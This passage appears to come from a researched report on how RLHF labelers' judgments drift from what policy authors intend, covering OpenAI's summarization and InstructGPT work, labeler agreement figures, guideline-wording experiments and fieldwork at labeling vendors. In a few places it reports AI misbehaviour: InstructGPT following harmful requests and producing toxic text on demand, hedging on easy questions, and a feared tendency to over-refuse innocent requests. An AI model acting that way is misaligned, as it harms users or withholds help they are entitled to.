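*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's next project, found more evidence in the labelers' favor. Its labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary, so the researchers reviewed 143 of these judgments. In 20 of them, the labelers had strongly favored the copied sentences. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline,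 and ten contained information that was not in the article. The researchers generally agreed with the labelers. The 2019 labelers had judged summaries from the same news collection, so some of what looked like value drift then was probably labelers noticing faults in the references that the researchers had missed. The shortcut was still a problem, because it would have rewarded a copied sentence whether or not it was the right one to copy.

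An accident in 2019 showed why labelers need a quick way to reach researchers. Labelers judging happy stories had been instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A coding error then reversed the reward while the researchers were asleep, and the model learned to write only explicit text. The researchers found out when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler halt training, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

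### Scale stayed, but the researchers trained the labelers

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues set out to correct the mismatch. They still used outside suppliers, including Scale, the labeling service Lionbridge, and the freelancing platform Upwork. The paper reports about 80 contractors. This time, though, the researchers instructed and checked the labelers themselves, on a website they had built for the purpose.

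The researchers first made many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for the larger group. The instructions named six qualities of a good summary, generally in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The 2019 Reddit instructions had named only one fault, invented details. Accuracy now came third, so labelers had less reason to prefer a copied sentence that was true but missed the point of the post. The researchers admitted that they had no firm rules for weighing one quality against another, and told labelers they would learn this "through practice and feedback".

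New labelers received paid training on a shared set of cases. On some cases, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. This meant the policy authors now compared labelers' answers directly with their own, whereas Scale had relied mainly on answers from its own trusted labelers.

During the main work, each labeler wrote down what a summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post. The researchers added this step to expose ambiguities, but it must also have made it harder to choose a summary merely because it was copied. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers could show labelers the cases they had disagreed on. Labelers could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room, at office hours or sometimes in a video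 call. They earned an hourly wage, which weakened the incentive to hurry.

The researchers also gave up continuous labeling. They sent out a large batch of comparisons, retrained the model on everything collected so far, and then sent out the next batch. This left time to find problems before the data reached the model. In most batches they repeated one kind of comparison to see whether the labelers' standards were shifting over the months, and found that their preferences stayed roughly constant.

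### How much did agreement improve?

The 2019 and 2020 agreement rates are not directly comparable because labelers chose among four outputs in 2019 and between two in 2020. The main text of the 2019 paper reports that researchers and labelers agreed 38 percent of the time on happy stories and 46 percent on Reddit summaries. In 2020 they agreed 77 percent of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree 25 percent of the time with four options and 50 percent with two. The measure κ corrects for this chance agreement. It rises from (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.28, for the 2019 summaries to (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.54, in 2020.

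The 2019 paper also contradicts itself on how often researchers agreed with labelers. The main text gives rates of 38 and 46 percent, but a table in the appendix lists those as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. In that table, researchers and labelers agreed 44 percent of the time on happy stories and 38 percent on Reddit summaries. The appendix is more likely to be right, because the main text cites it for the details and it explains the method, in which two researchers labeled each of 100 comparisons that five labelers had also answered. Someone probably copied the wrong row into the main text. Kaufmann and colleagues repeat the main text's figures in their survey.

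| Who is compared | 2019, happy stories | 2019, Reddit summaries | 2020, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% (κ 0.49) | 61% (κ 0.48) | 73% (κ 0.46) |
| Researcher and labeler, 2019 appendix | 44% (κ 0.25) | 38% (κ 0.17) | 77% (κ 0.54) |
| Researcher and labeler, 2019 main text | 38% (κ 0.17) | 46% (κ 0.28) | 77% (κ 0.54) |
| Two labelers | 38% (κ 0.17) | 46% (κ 0.28) | 72% (κ 0.44) |

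The researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, so the choices were about as hard in 2020 as in 2019, at least for people who knew what they were looking for. (The 2019 main text rounds the researchers' rate to 60 percent, which gives 0.47.) Agreement between researchers and labelers was far lower than this in 2019, somewhere between 0.17 and 0.28, but rose to 0.54 in 2020, matching the researchers' agreement with one another. The labelers' apparent lead of four points in 2020 is within the margins of error.

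The 77 percent comes from the comparisons that the researchers had labeled most often, which were between summaries written by one model. For the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73 percent, or 0.46. Even the least favorable pairing of the Reddit figures, 0.28 in 2019 with 0.46 in 2020, shows a clear improvement.

If the appendix is right, its figures also suggest what went wrong in 2019. On happy stories, labelers agreed with the researchers slightly more often than with each other, as expected if their errors were scattered. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with each other more (0.28 against 0.17), as expected if they shared a misreading. The evidence is weak because the researchers' sample was small and the gap of eight percentage points could be partly luck. The copying shortcut can't explain much of the gap, because the 100 comparisons used outputs from the original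 model, which seldom copied whole sentences. Agreement may have been even lower on the trained model's outputs, where the shortcut would have decided many more choices.

Closer contact with the labelers may explain much of the improvement, but the researchers changed the instructions, the suppliers and the timing together, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Labelers in 2020 also judged summaries from different models, and the researchers had filtered the Reddit posts to remove very short reference summaries and other unsuitable material. Labelers in 2019 always had to choose one output, while the 2020 agreement rates leave out every comparison on which either person was indifferent, which tends to raise agreement by removing the closest calls.

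The researchers also kept labelers who agreed with them and fired the weakest, which would have raised agreement even if nobody had learned anything from the chat room. Neither project ran an experiment that gave the same group of labelers either a short text or the full training, which would separate the effect of training from that of selection.

In the 2020 paper, the researchers agreed with one another about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80 percent of the time on the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95 percent of the time, so much of their disagreement was not a fixed difference in taste. They may have pointed out things that others had missed, or they may have given way to one another. The agreement rate would look the same either way.

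Some of the labelers' remaining disagreement with the researchers was random. Where the researchers had enough overlapping labels, they took the majority choice of three labelers, which raised agreement with their own judgments from 72 to 77 percent. But they usually bought only one label per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible. Leaving out the labelers who agreed with them least did not improve the reward model, which suggests that even those labelers' work helped the model more than it hurt.

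### InstructGPT: screened labelers and two sets of priorities

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the same methods from summarizing Reddit posts to almost anything that OpenAI's customers might ask for, including stories and medical questions. The result was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale, wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs.

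Before hiring labelers, the researchers compared each candidate's judgments with their own on two tasks, flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs, and looked for about 75 percent agreement on both. They also graded answers to delicate requests and asked the candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective. As in 2020, the researchers trained the people they hired and answered their questions in a chat room.

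The instructions changed during the project as the researchers gave feedback, corrected confusing passages and, in their words, "developed a better understanding of what we wanted to measure". Early and later labels could therefore follow different rules even if no labeler misread the instructions.

The researchers made the largest change deliberately. While labelers were producing the training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the order because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". If a customer asked for a confident advertisement claiming that a herbal tea cures migraines, labelers following the training rule should prefer the most persuasive advertisement, while those following the evaluation rule should prefer an output that avoids the false claim.

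The researchers did not put harmlessness first in training because they would have had to teach the model to refuse some requests, and they worried that it would start refusing innocent ones. They left that problem for later work. One result was that the model usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

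The labelers received the rule that the researchers meant to give them, so this was not value drift. But an auditor who compared the training labels with the evaluation instructions would find a large gap and might blame the labelers or the vendor. Auditors have to compare the labels with the instructions in force when the labelers worked, and ask the policy authors whether they intended those instructions.

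The researchers also told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. This made sense for difficult questions, but InstructGPT hedged on easy ones too. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed possible factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers tended to reward hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same. They did not test whether the labelers or the reward model contributed more to the excessive hedging.

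The InstructGPT paper reports that labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time and compares this with the 73 percent rate at which researchers had agreed with each other in 2020. The comparison is easy to misread, because neither figure measures how often labelers agreed with researchers. A second group of labelers, from the same suppliers but not screened, agreed with each other even more often, at 77.3 percent. The screening test did compare candidates with the researchers, but it could not show whether they still agreed months later, under revised instructions.

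### What is known about agreement rates today?

These three papers describe one company's practice up to early 2022. They do not show how closely labelers at OpenAI or any other lab match its policy authors in 2026. The rates of agreement between researchers and labelers in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey also come from these papers.

The 2020 result may not carry over. The researchers who answered questions in the chat room had set the standard themselves, for a single task, and they had about 80 contractors. Project Lily involves hundreds of contractors, and dozens of people have contributed to OpenAI's Model Spec, so there may be no single author who can answer a labeler's question. But labs have had years to improve their training and checks.

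It is also less clear what labelers should aim for with a general assistant. Stiennon and colleagues warned that researchers' own labels are probably not a suitable gold standard where people disagree about how a model should behave, and said that labelers should include people from the groups the model affects.

A lab that published an agreement rate now would have to say whose judgments it used, how many options labelers had, how it handled ties and how hard the cases were. In the 2020 project alone, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest.

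## How do guideline writers change what a policy means?

OpenAI's researchers wrote their own labeling instructions in 2019 and still left out a rule against copying. In a larger company, a guideline writer usually has to interpret other people's standard, and the policy rarely covers everything a labeler needs to know. The writer has to decide which question labelers will answer, how serious a fault must be to count, which criterion takes priority when two conflict, which examples to show, what to leave out, and when to revise the text. Each decision can change the labels, even if every labeler follows the guideline exactly.

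### One rule on medical advice, three guidelines

Suppose a policy contains the sentence "Help people with health questions, but don't take the place of a doctor." A user has had heartburn most nights for a week and wants to know what to do. The model produces four answers:

- Answer A advises the user to see a doctor and adds nothing else.
- Answer B explains what heartburn is, names the main kinds of medicine for it and lists the warning signs, such as trouble swallowing, that call for a doctor. It doesn't recommend a treatment.
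- Answer C contains everything in B and also recommends a particular over-the-counter medicine, at the dose printed on the packet.
- Answer D tells the user that the problem is acid reflux, recommends the same medicine and dose, and adds that there is no need to see a doctor.

Three guideline writers each turn the policy's sentence into an instruction. The first thinks about how doctors diagnose and prescribe, and writes a no-dose guideline: "Reject any answer that gives a diagnosis or a dose." The second thinks about what could happen to the user and writes a no-delay guideline: "Reject any answer that could delay care the user needs." The third gives more weight to the word "help" and writes a try-today guideline: "Accept an answer only if it gives the user a treatment to try today and lists the symptoms that need a doctor."

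| Answer | No-dose guideline | No-delay guideline | Try-today guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: see a doctor | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| B: information and warning signs | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| C: the same, plus a medicine and dose | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| D: diagnosis, dose, no doctor needed | Reject | Reject | Reject |

All three guidelines are fair readings of the sentence, and no labeler has made a mistake. Yet the no-dose and try-today guidelines produce opposite labels for three of the four answers. If the company trains on comparisons that rank accepted answers above rejected ones, the model learns from the no-dose labels to withhold the medicine's name and dose, and from the try-today labels to supply them. The no-delay labels contain no preference between B and C.

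Answer D fails under all three guidelines, so labelers trained on any of them would pass an entrance test made up of such clear cases. A policy author who approved a guideline after looking at a few answers like D wouldn't notice how the guidelines differ either, and would need to see answers like B and C.

### Do labelers report facts or judge the answer?

The writer of the no-dose guideline still has to choose what to ask labelers. Labelers could report whether an answer contains a diagnosis or a dose, and software could then reject every answer that does. Or they could read the rule and judge whether the answer breaks it. The two methods seem equivalent, since breaking the rule depends only on those two facts.

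Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether such methods are equivalent. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a code for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure or high sugar content, and was tested on 2,000 pictures or comments. For each item, 20 people who were not told the rule ticked the features they saw, and a program counted any tick as a violation. Another 20 people per item saw the rule, judged whether the item broke it and picked the features that justified their verdict.

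The facts-only method produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results for 38 percent of all meals, and for 63 percent of the meals on which the facts-only labelers were divided. The effect was much weaker for comments, which are the closest of the four to a chatbot's answers. Only 3.5 percent of individual comments showed a significant difference, which chance alone could produce at the researchers' 5 percent significance level, but the small average gap was real.

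Part of the gap may come from errors adding up across features. If a labeler wrongly ticks each of three features 5 percent of the time, a picture with none of them will be counted as breaking the rule about 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.95³). But people who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so this can't explain the whole gap. A lack of context can't either, because the gap remained when the researchers gave facts-only labelers context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Asking whether an item complied, instead of whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference.

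Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether something is a violation, because a wrong judgment could harm someone in a way that a wrong description would not. That motive may be weaker when people judge chatbot answers, since rejecting an answer harms nobody in particular.

The choice of question also affected the trained models. Those trained on the facts-only labels flagged more innocent items as violations. On average, they lost about as much accuracy as if the researchers had added 20 to 40 percent random noise to the labels or thrown away 50 to 95 percent of the training data. The test used people's direct verdicts as the correct answers, which favored models trained on such verdicts. Those answers are right if the aim is to reproduce human judgment. But if the policy author wants every dose rejected, including the one printed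 on the packet, then the labelers' leniency is value drift and the guideline writer should use the checklist.

### How serious does a fault have to be?

Changing a single verb can change how strict a guideline is. Under the no-delay guideline, labelers reject answers that "could" delay care the user needs. If the writer changes this to "would probably delay", Answer D passes, because most people with a week of heartburn don't need a doctor. The writer might make that change merely to stop labelers from rejecting everything.

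The threshold can also affect how much it matters who the labelers are. *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) uses four guidelines that other researchers had written for finding arguments in text. The loosest counted any opinionated claim as an argument. Another required a sentence to support or contest the topic clearly, and the two strictest also required reasoning or evidence. One guideline had never been public, so Jakobsen and colleagues reconstructed it from a published description, and its original authors confirmed that the result was similar.

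The researchers then had 1,013 Americans label 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage. Each person received one guideline and about ten sentences. Every sentence got one label each from a liberal woman, a liberal man, a conservative woman and a conservative man under each guideline, for a total of 16 labels per sentence.

As expected, labelers found the fewest arguments under the strictest guideline. Under the loosest guideline, the labels did not differ significantly by politics, gender or age, but under the other three they differed by politics and gender, and conservative men in particular counted more sentences as arguments. A company using one of those three guidelines would get different data if its vendor recruited different people, even if everyone followed the instructions.

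Strictness may not explain the gaps, because the guidelines also differed in wording and length, and the loosest was the only one that didn't require labelers to consider how a sentence related to the topic. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that complexity doesn't explain the gaps.

Under the loosest guideline, the groups counted about the same share of sentences as arguments but often chose different sentences. Two members of the same group, such as two liberal women, might have disagreed just as often. The study collected only one label per sentence from each group under each guideline, so it can't show how much of the disagreement came from group membership.

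The researchers also trained BERT, a small language model, on each group's labels for one topic and tested it on all the groups' labels for the other. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed arguments and false alarms. The average score was 0.68 under the loosest guideline and 0.48 under the strictest. Some of that drop is probably due to the measure itself, which tends to be lower when there are fewer arguments to find.

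### Which criterion wins?

The policy's sentence about health gives two aims, helping people and not replacing a doctor, without ranking them. The no-dose guideline puts not replacing a doctor first whenever the two conflict, while the try-today guideline tends to favor helping people. If guideline writers don't rank the aims either, labelers must choose. OpenAI's researchers ranked their criteria openly for InstructGPT, and rubric designers rank theirs with numerical weights.

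Buyl and colleagues estimated how often the ranking of principles matters when comparing chatbot responses. They used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o judge which of two responses each principle favored. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of the comparisons in hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers used the labelers' choices in those cases to work out which principles usually took priority. In hh-rlhf, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked near the top, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. This order makes sense because this part of the dataset was about avoiding harm.

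A guideline writer can also change how principles are ranked by changing the question labelers answer. PKU-SafeRLHF records which response labelers preferred overall, which they found more helpful and which they found safer. Compared with the ranking of principles implied by the overall preferences, the ranking from the helpfulness labels reversed the order of about 26 percent of pairs of principles, and the ranking from the safety labels reversed about 32 percent. The exact figures depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles, but a company that replaced "which is better?" with "which is safer?" would change how its labels rank the principles, even if its list of principles stayed the same.

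### What do the examples teach?

Suppose the no-dose guideline comes with three examples of forbidden doses, all for prescription drugs. A careful labeler may conclude that the dose on an over-the-counter packet is fine, and accept Answer C. If one of the examples is about aspirin instead, the same labeler will reject Answer C, even though the rule's wording is the same.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied how crowd workers copy patterns from the examples in their instructions. They examined 14 benchmarks (collections of test questions for language models) whose instructions typically contained fewer than ten examples. On average, 73 percent of a benchmark's examples shared one word pattern, which also appeared in about 60 percent of the items the workers wrote. In the part of the MC-TACO benchmark about how long events last, all three examples used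 "how long", as did 88 percent of the test questions.

Some of this overlap is natural, because "how long" is an obvious way to ask about duration. To separate this from the influence of the examples, the researchers asked graduate students in language processing to write questions with and without them. "How long" appeared in 68 percent of the duration questions when the instructions contained examples, and in 38 percent when they didn't. In a task about identifying who or what a word refers to, "What is the name" rose from 8 percent without examples to 32 percent with them. Both increases were large, but their sizes are uncertain because there were only ten participants.

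The patterns also affected models. Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the benchmarks, using only questions that contained the dominant pattern. The smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it. The larger models averaged 54.5 and 50.0. When training included all the questions, the gap shrank to 4 points for the smaller models and 1.4 points for the larger ones. A benchmark full of one kind of question can therefore make a model seem better at the task than it is, though the problem was smaller for the larger models and may be smaller still for current ones.

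These workers were writing questions, while most labelers in RLHF choose between answers, so this is only indirect evidence about rating. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of examples. This would also help with ratings, because labelers who inferred the wrong rule from their examples wouldn't all infer the same one.

### What happens when the guideline doesn't cover a case?

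Labelers have to answer even when the guideline doesn't cover a case, so they use rules of their own. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to infer these rules from labels. They used DICES, a public collection of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. For each conversation, 123 people had judged whether the chatbot's response was safe.

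The researchers first described each conversation with simple concepts, such as "the model changes the subject". They then fitted a short set of rules to each person's labels. A rule might classify a response as unsafe if the user presented a falsehood as true and the chatbot kindly changed the subject. Finally, they compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

Some people had misunderstood the instructions and marked a response as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such responses safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either case. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall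 of ice. The chatbot spoke warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this response unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it.

The method infers people's rules without asking them, so a rule can fit someone's labels without being the reason for them. In a test with known answers, Oesterling and colleagues told one GPT-4o grader to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules did show the difference. But they don't report how many people followed each of the private rules in DICES.

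Vague words cause a similar problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" can mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. For the heartburn question, the practical labeler would choose Answer C, and one who mainly wanted to comfort the user might even choose D. Each could give the same answers if retested a month later, so a consistency check wouldn't reveal that they were measuring different things.

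Disagreement among labelers can at least alert the guideline writer to a gap in the guidelines, unless a vendor's team lead has already filled it by telling everyone to accept, for example, any change of subject.

### When should the writer revise?

Guideline writers revise their instructions as they learn from the labels. Mercor, which supplies labelers to AI developers, treats instructions as a "living document" in its advice *Writing great instructions* and lists answers to frequent questions among their usual contents. Each new answer may add a rule that earlier labelers didn't have.

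Suppose a company collects 600 comparisons between answers like B and C under the no-dose guideline, and labelers prefer B every time. The policy team then decides that the model has become too timid, so the writer switches to the try-today guideline, and labelers prefer C in the next 400 comparisons. B has now won 60 percent of the comparisons, which looks like disagreement among labelers even though they all agreed under each guideline. A reward model trained on all 1,000 comparisons would still score B higher, and the chatbot would learn to withhold the dose when the company now wants it to give the dose. C would have to win more than 600 comparisons under the new guideline to score higher than B.

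The company could drop or relabel the old comparisons, but only if it had recorded which version of the guideline applied to each label. Anyone who compares a leaked guideline with a company's policy needs the same information. Leaving the guideline alone is also a problem, because labelers keep applying a rule that the writer knows is wrong. A sensible compromise is to correct serious faults at once and save small clarifications for the next batch.

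### Do instructions carry the client's worldview?

Before any of these choices, someone has to decide which categories exist. In *Wisdom for the Crowd*, Miceli and Posada (2021) studied 210 documents containing instructions that clients had written for data workers in Argentina and Venezuela. They also interviewed 27 people, including workers and developers of computer vision systems, which interpret images. They examined what the clients took for granted in the documents, how the instructions were used, and the conditions in which people worked.

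They report preliminary findings that the instructions imposed the clients' view of the world and followed their commercial goals. Most instructions for sorting people by race used categories based on US conventions. Instructions for self-driving cars listed North American road signs and animals that made little sense to Latin American workers. When workers at the Argentine company were unsure what an instruction meant, most said they would ask the client, who knew what the system was for and how it would be sold.

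This kind of reading can show which categories were available and which were missing. Even a careful worker can't record a distinction that the form doesn't include. The interviews show whether workers thought it was their place to question the categories, which the labels alone couldn't show.

But the study didn't have people label the same images under different instructions, so it can't show how many labels would have changed. It also can't show where in the client's organization a category came from. The policy author may have chosen it deliberately, or a guideline writer may have copied it from an old project, and only the second could be value drift. North American road signs may be what the client needs if the car will drive in North America. Racial categories are more serious, since the resulting system may classify people who don't recognize the categories. Even there, Miceli and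 Posada object mainly to the client's power to impose its intentions, not to a failure to pass them on.

The collection isn't representative of the industry either. One platform's labeling instructions for self-driving cars account for 152 of the 210 documents, and only six came from the Argentine company. These computer vision tasks may also leave labelers less freedom than comparing two chatbot responses.

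### Has anyone repeated these experiments with chatbots?

There are few direct replications. The experiments on examples, thresholds and facts date from 2022 and 2023, and none used chatbot preference data or had a rule's author label the same items. The results therefore show that guidelines change labels, but not whether the changes brought the labels closer to what the author wanted.

Cost and secrecy make it hard for outsiders to study how a guideline's wording affects labels. Lambert estimates that collecting human preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and notes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data. A university team usually can't take a lab's comparisons, change one sentence in the guideline and have people label them again.

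Dsouza and Kovatchev's *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) has the closest design with human labelers. They had people label the same RLHF data several times to test whether disagreement came mainly from the items, the choice of labelers or how the researchers formulated the task. Ghafouri and colleagues varied the labelers instead of the guideline. When they removed the least consistent labelers from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Whoever writes the rule for excluding labelers can therefore change the data without changing the guideline.

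The most direct test of guidelines, *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used a version of Meta's Llama model as the labeler. The model scored chatbot responses under six different prompts, and the researchers trained a smaller model on each set of results and measured it on five benchmarks. When the labeler compared responses in pairs without a guideline, the trained model averaged 41.5 points. Adding a general guideline made almost no difference (41.3). Also requiring an explanation gave an average of 41.2, which fell to 40.3 when the guideline became more detailed. The best result, 43.5, came from scoring one response at a time with no guideline.

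He and colleagues conclude that detailed checklists restrict the grader's judgment. But the differences among the guidelines were small, and language models had written the detailed ones. The benchmarks also measured general abilities such as coding, mathematics and following instructions, not whether the trained model followed a particular company's policy. A company could write a guideline that stopped its chatbot from ever naming a dose, as it wanted, and the chatbot's benchmark scores might well fall.

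## What happens to instructions inside a labeling company?

Even a clear guideline has to pass through the company that employs the labelers. A manager explains it, labelers ask about cases it doesn't cover, someone rules on them, a reviewer corrects the work, and a score records how often each labeler needed correcting. At any of these steps, people can start following a rule that isn't in the guideline. The rule may exist only as a remark in a meeting, a chat message, or a habit that a newcomer copies from a colleague, and the client may never hear of it.

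The most detailed accounts, mostly of image labeling, come from researchers who visited labeling companies or interviewed people in the business. Miceli and colleagues did their fieldwork in June and July 2019 at a company in Buenos Aires with about 200 salaried workers and at one in Sofia where three employees managed about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. Their 24 interviews included interviews with managers of labeling companies elsewhere and staff of a Berlin company that uses labeled images. None of these workplace studies compared finished labels with the answers the client would have given, so they can show where a rule could change but seldom how many labels changed as a result.

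### What does the briefing add?

One of the Sofia projects began with unusually thorough instructions. A Spanish client wanted labels for photographs of damaged cars, probably for an app to process insurance claims. For each photograph, a labeler chose the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. The client sent a PDF with step-by-step instructions and example pictures, and had also built the labeling software.

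The labelers received the instructions through two people, Eva and Ali (both pseudonyms). Eva, the company's founder, called five freelancers to the office, explained the task in English and showed them examples. Ali, who ran the project day to day, translated for those who knew little English. The freelancers then tried the task while Ali walked around, answered questions and commented on how easy it was. Ali didn't know what the photographs were for, and Eva had only a rough idea.

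Both the translation and the choice of examples could have added a rule. Suppose the PDF defined severe damage as damage that requires a new part, but Ali translated "severe" with an Arabic word closer to "dangerous". Labelers might then classify a ruined but harmless door panel as moderately damaged, and nothing in the client's document would explain why. It is not known whether anything like this happened. The client regarded its labels as a trade secret, so Miceli and colleagues could not publish them.

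*Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) found that labeling companies sometimes skipped training to meet a deadline, especially for workers who joined a project halfway through. The paper draws on interviews with 25 labelers in India, ten people who managed labeling projects in several countries, and twelve practitioners who used the data. Training for a new project usually took a few days. Workers who missed it learned by sitting beside an experienced colleague and watching. They would have picked up the colleague's private shortcuts along with the guideline, with no way to tell them apart.

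Colleagues can also improve instructions by passing on what they have learned. One labeler found that looking through a whole folder of images before labeling the first one prevented mistakes, a step the company's general training didn't mention. Team leads often passed on this kind of knowledge in project briefings.

A vendor may also rewrite the guideline before the briefing. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutions about data for driver-assistance and self-driving systems. A specialist at a labeling company said the company frequently revised clients' guidelines because labelers "should not have to read 140 pages". A shorter text may well produce better labels, but whoever shortens it has to decide which exceptions to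 drop and may not know why the client included them.

Saeeda and colleagues list "misaligned hand-offs" among 18 recurring kinds of error, and report that inconsistencies often arise between client, quality and annotation teams when nobody documents what they have agreed. A university researcher told them that carmakers' requirements may not go directly to suppliers, and that instructions are "incomplete or altered" by the time labelers see them. A machine learning specialist at a carmaker said that teams labeling their own data can lose details too, because they may explain them in meetings instead of writing them down, and people forget. Moving the work in-house wouldn't solve the problem by itself. The study collected experts' opinions and kept only problems that came up more than three times across the interviews, so it suggests that these losses are common complaints but doesn't measure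 how often they happen.

### Who answers a labeler's question?

Briefings don't cover everything, so labelers need ways to ask questions. In the car project, labelers working from home sent theirs to Ali through a Slack channel. In Buenos Aires, a reviewer took labelers' questions to a team leader, who could pass them to the quality department, which could ask the client. The labelers Wang and colleagues interviewed often used WhatsApp groups, although most of their companies banned personal messaging apps for work. Only problems that labelers, checkers and team leads could not solve among themselves reached the client.

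A labeling vendor sensibly answers minor questions itself, since no client wants to be consulted about all of them. But each answer is a small policy decision, and the client can't correct a decision it never hears about. The vendor passes only the questions it finds hard to the client, so the client doesn't hear about cases the vendor finds easy and gets wrong.

Another Sofia project shows how little may be discussed. A local company wanted labeled photographs of people for facial recognition on phones. Its emailed instructions were to draw a box around each face and record the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. The ethnic categories were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". There was no category for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the labelers came from. The age groups also overlapped, so a 16-year-old could count as either a girl or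 a woman.

Ali said, "I think this is a project nobody asked me about," and took the lack of questions as a sign that the task was easy. When a researcher asked how labelers could tell whether someone was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around a person's eyes. The emailed instructions did not mention wrinkles, and this unwritten rule might have gone unnoticed if the researcher hadn't asked. Some of the apparent certainty may come from the interviews, since many of the Sofia labelers spoke limited English and the researchers note that some gave oversimplified answers.

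A team in Buenos Aires had to choose labeling categories without an answer from the client, a large company that was testing several vendors by asking them to count and classify the vehicles entering a gas station on video. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the team's quality analyst said. Three labelers, a reviewer, a team leader and the analyst watched the first hour together. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pickups, SUVs and semi-trucks when labelers suggested them and the leader and analyst agreed. They also debated whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

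Miceli and colleagues conclude that labelers in this position ask what the client would want instead of what the data contains. That makes sense only if the client wants labelers to apply its judgment rather than give their own honest reactions, and even then, guessing is a poor way to find out what the client wants.

Over time, a vendor's rulings can become a second guideline. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020), in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, drew on a workshop with more than 30 experienced project managers at Bloomberg, the financial data company. They say that vendors may keep their own detailed notes for training new labelers. They prefer the client's guideline to be the only written reference, but accept such notes from a vendor with a long record of high-quality work, provided the client's project managers check them for accuracy and consistency. This check is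 important because the vendor may have calculated its quality record by scoring labelers against its own notes, in which case the record is no reason to trust the notes.

The guide also distinguishes updates, which clarify a guideline, from modifications, which change it and so affect labels already collected. A team lead who answers a question in a chat channel may not know whether the answer is an update or a modification. For example, "Ignore scratches shorter than a finger" may be what the client always meant, or it may contradict several thousand labels from the previous month. Tseng and colleagues recommend putting every change in writing with the date it takes effect, and having all the responsible managers approve any modification.

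If a client uses agreement between labelers as a quality check, the labelers should not discuss their items or seek guidance beyond the written text, a rule that chat groups easily break. At the two Indian centers that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues observed for 160 hours, labelers often tilted their screens toward a neighbor and asked for an opinion, which helped them with blurry video and unfamiliar products. But when two labelers settle a case together, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the guideline was clear.

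### How does a correction become a rule?

Labelers also learn rules from rejected work. One labeler in the study by Wang and colleagues had worked on a project marking roadside grass. The client rejected the finished work because it did not separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guideline. The labeler objected that the two were hard to tell apart in some images, and that the difference did not matter behind a fence, where the car would never drive. Nobody acted on the objection, which others attributed to laziness.

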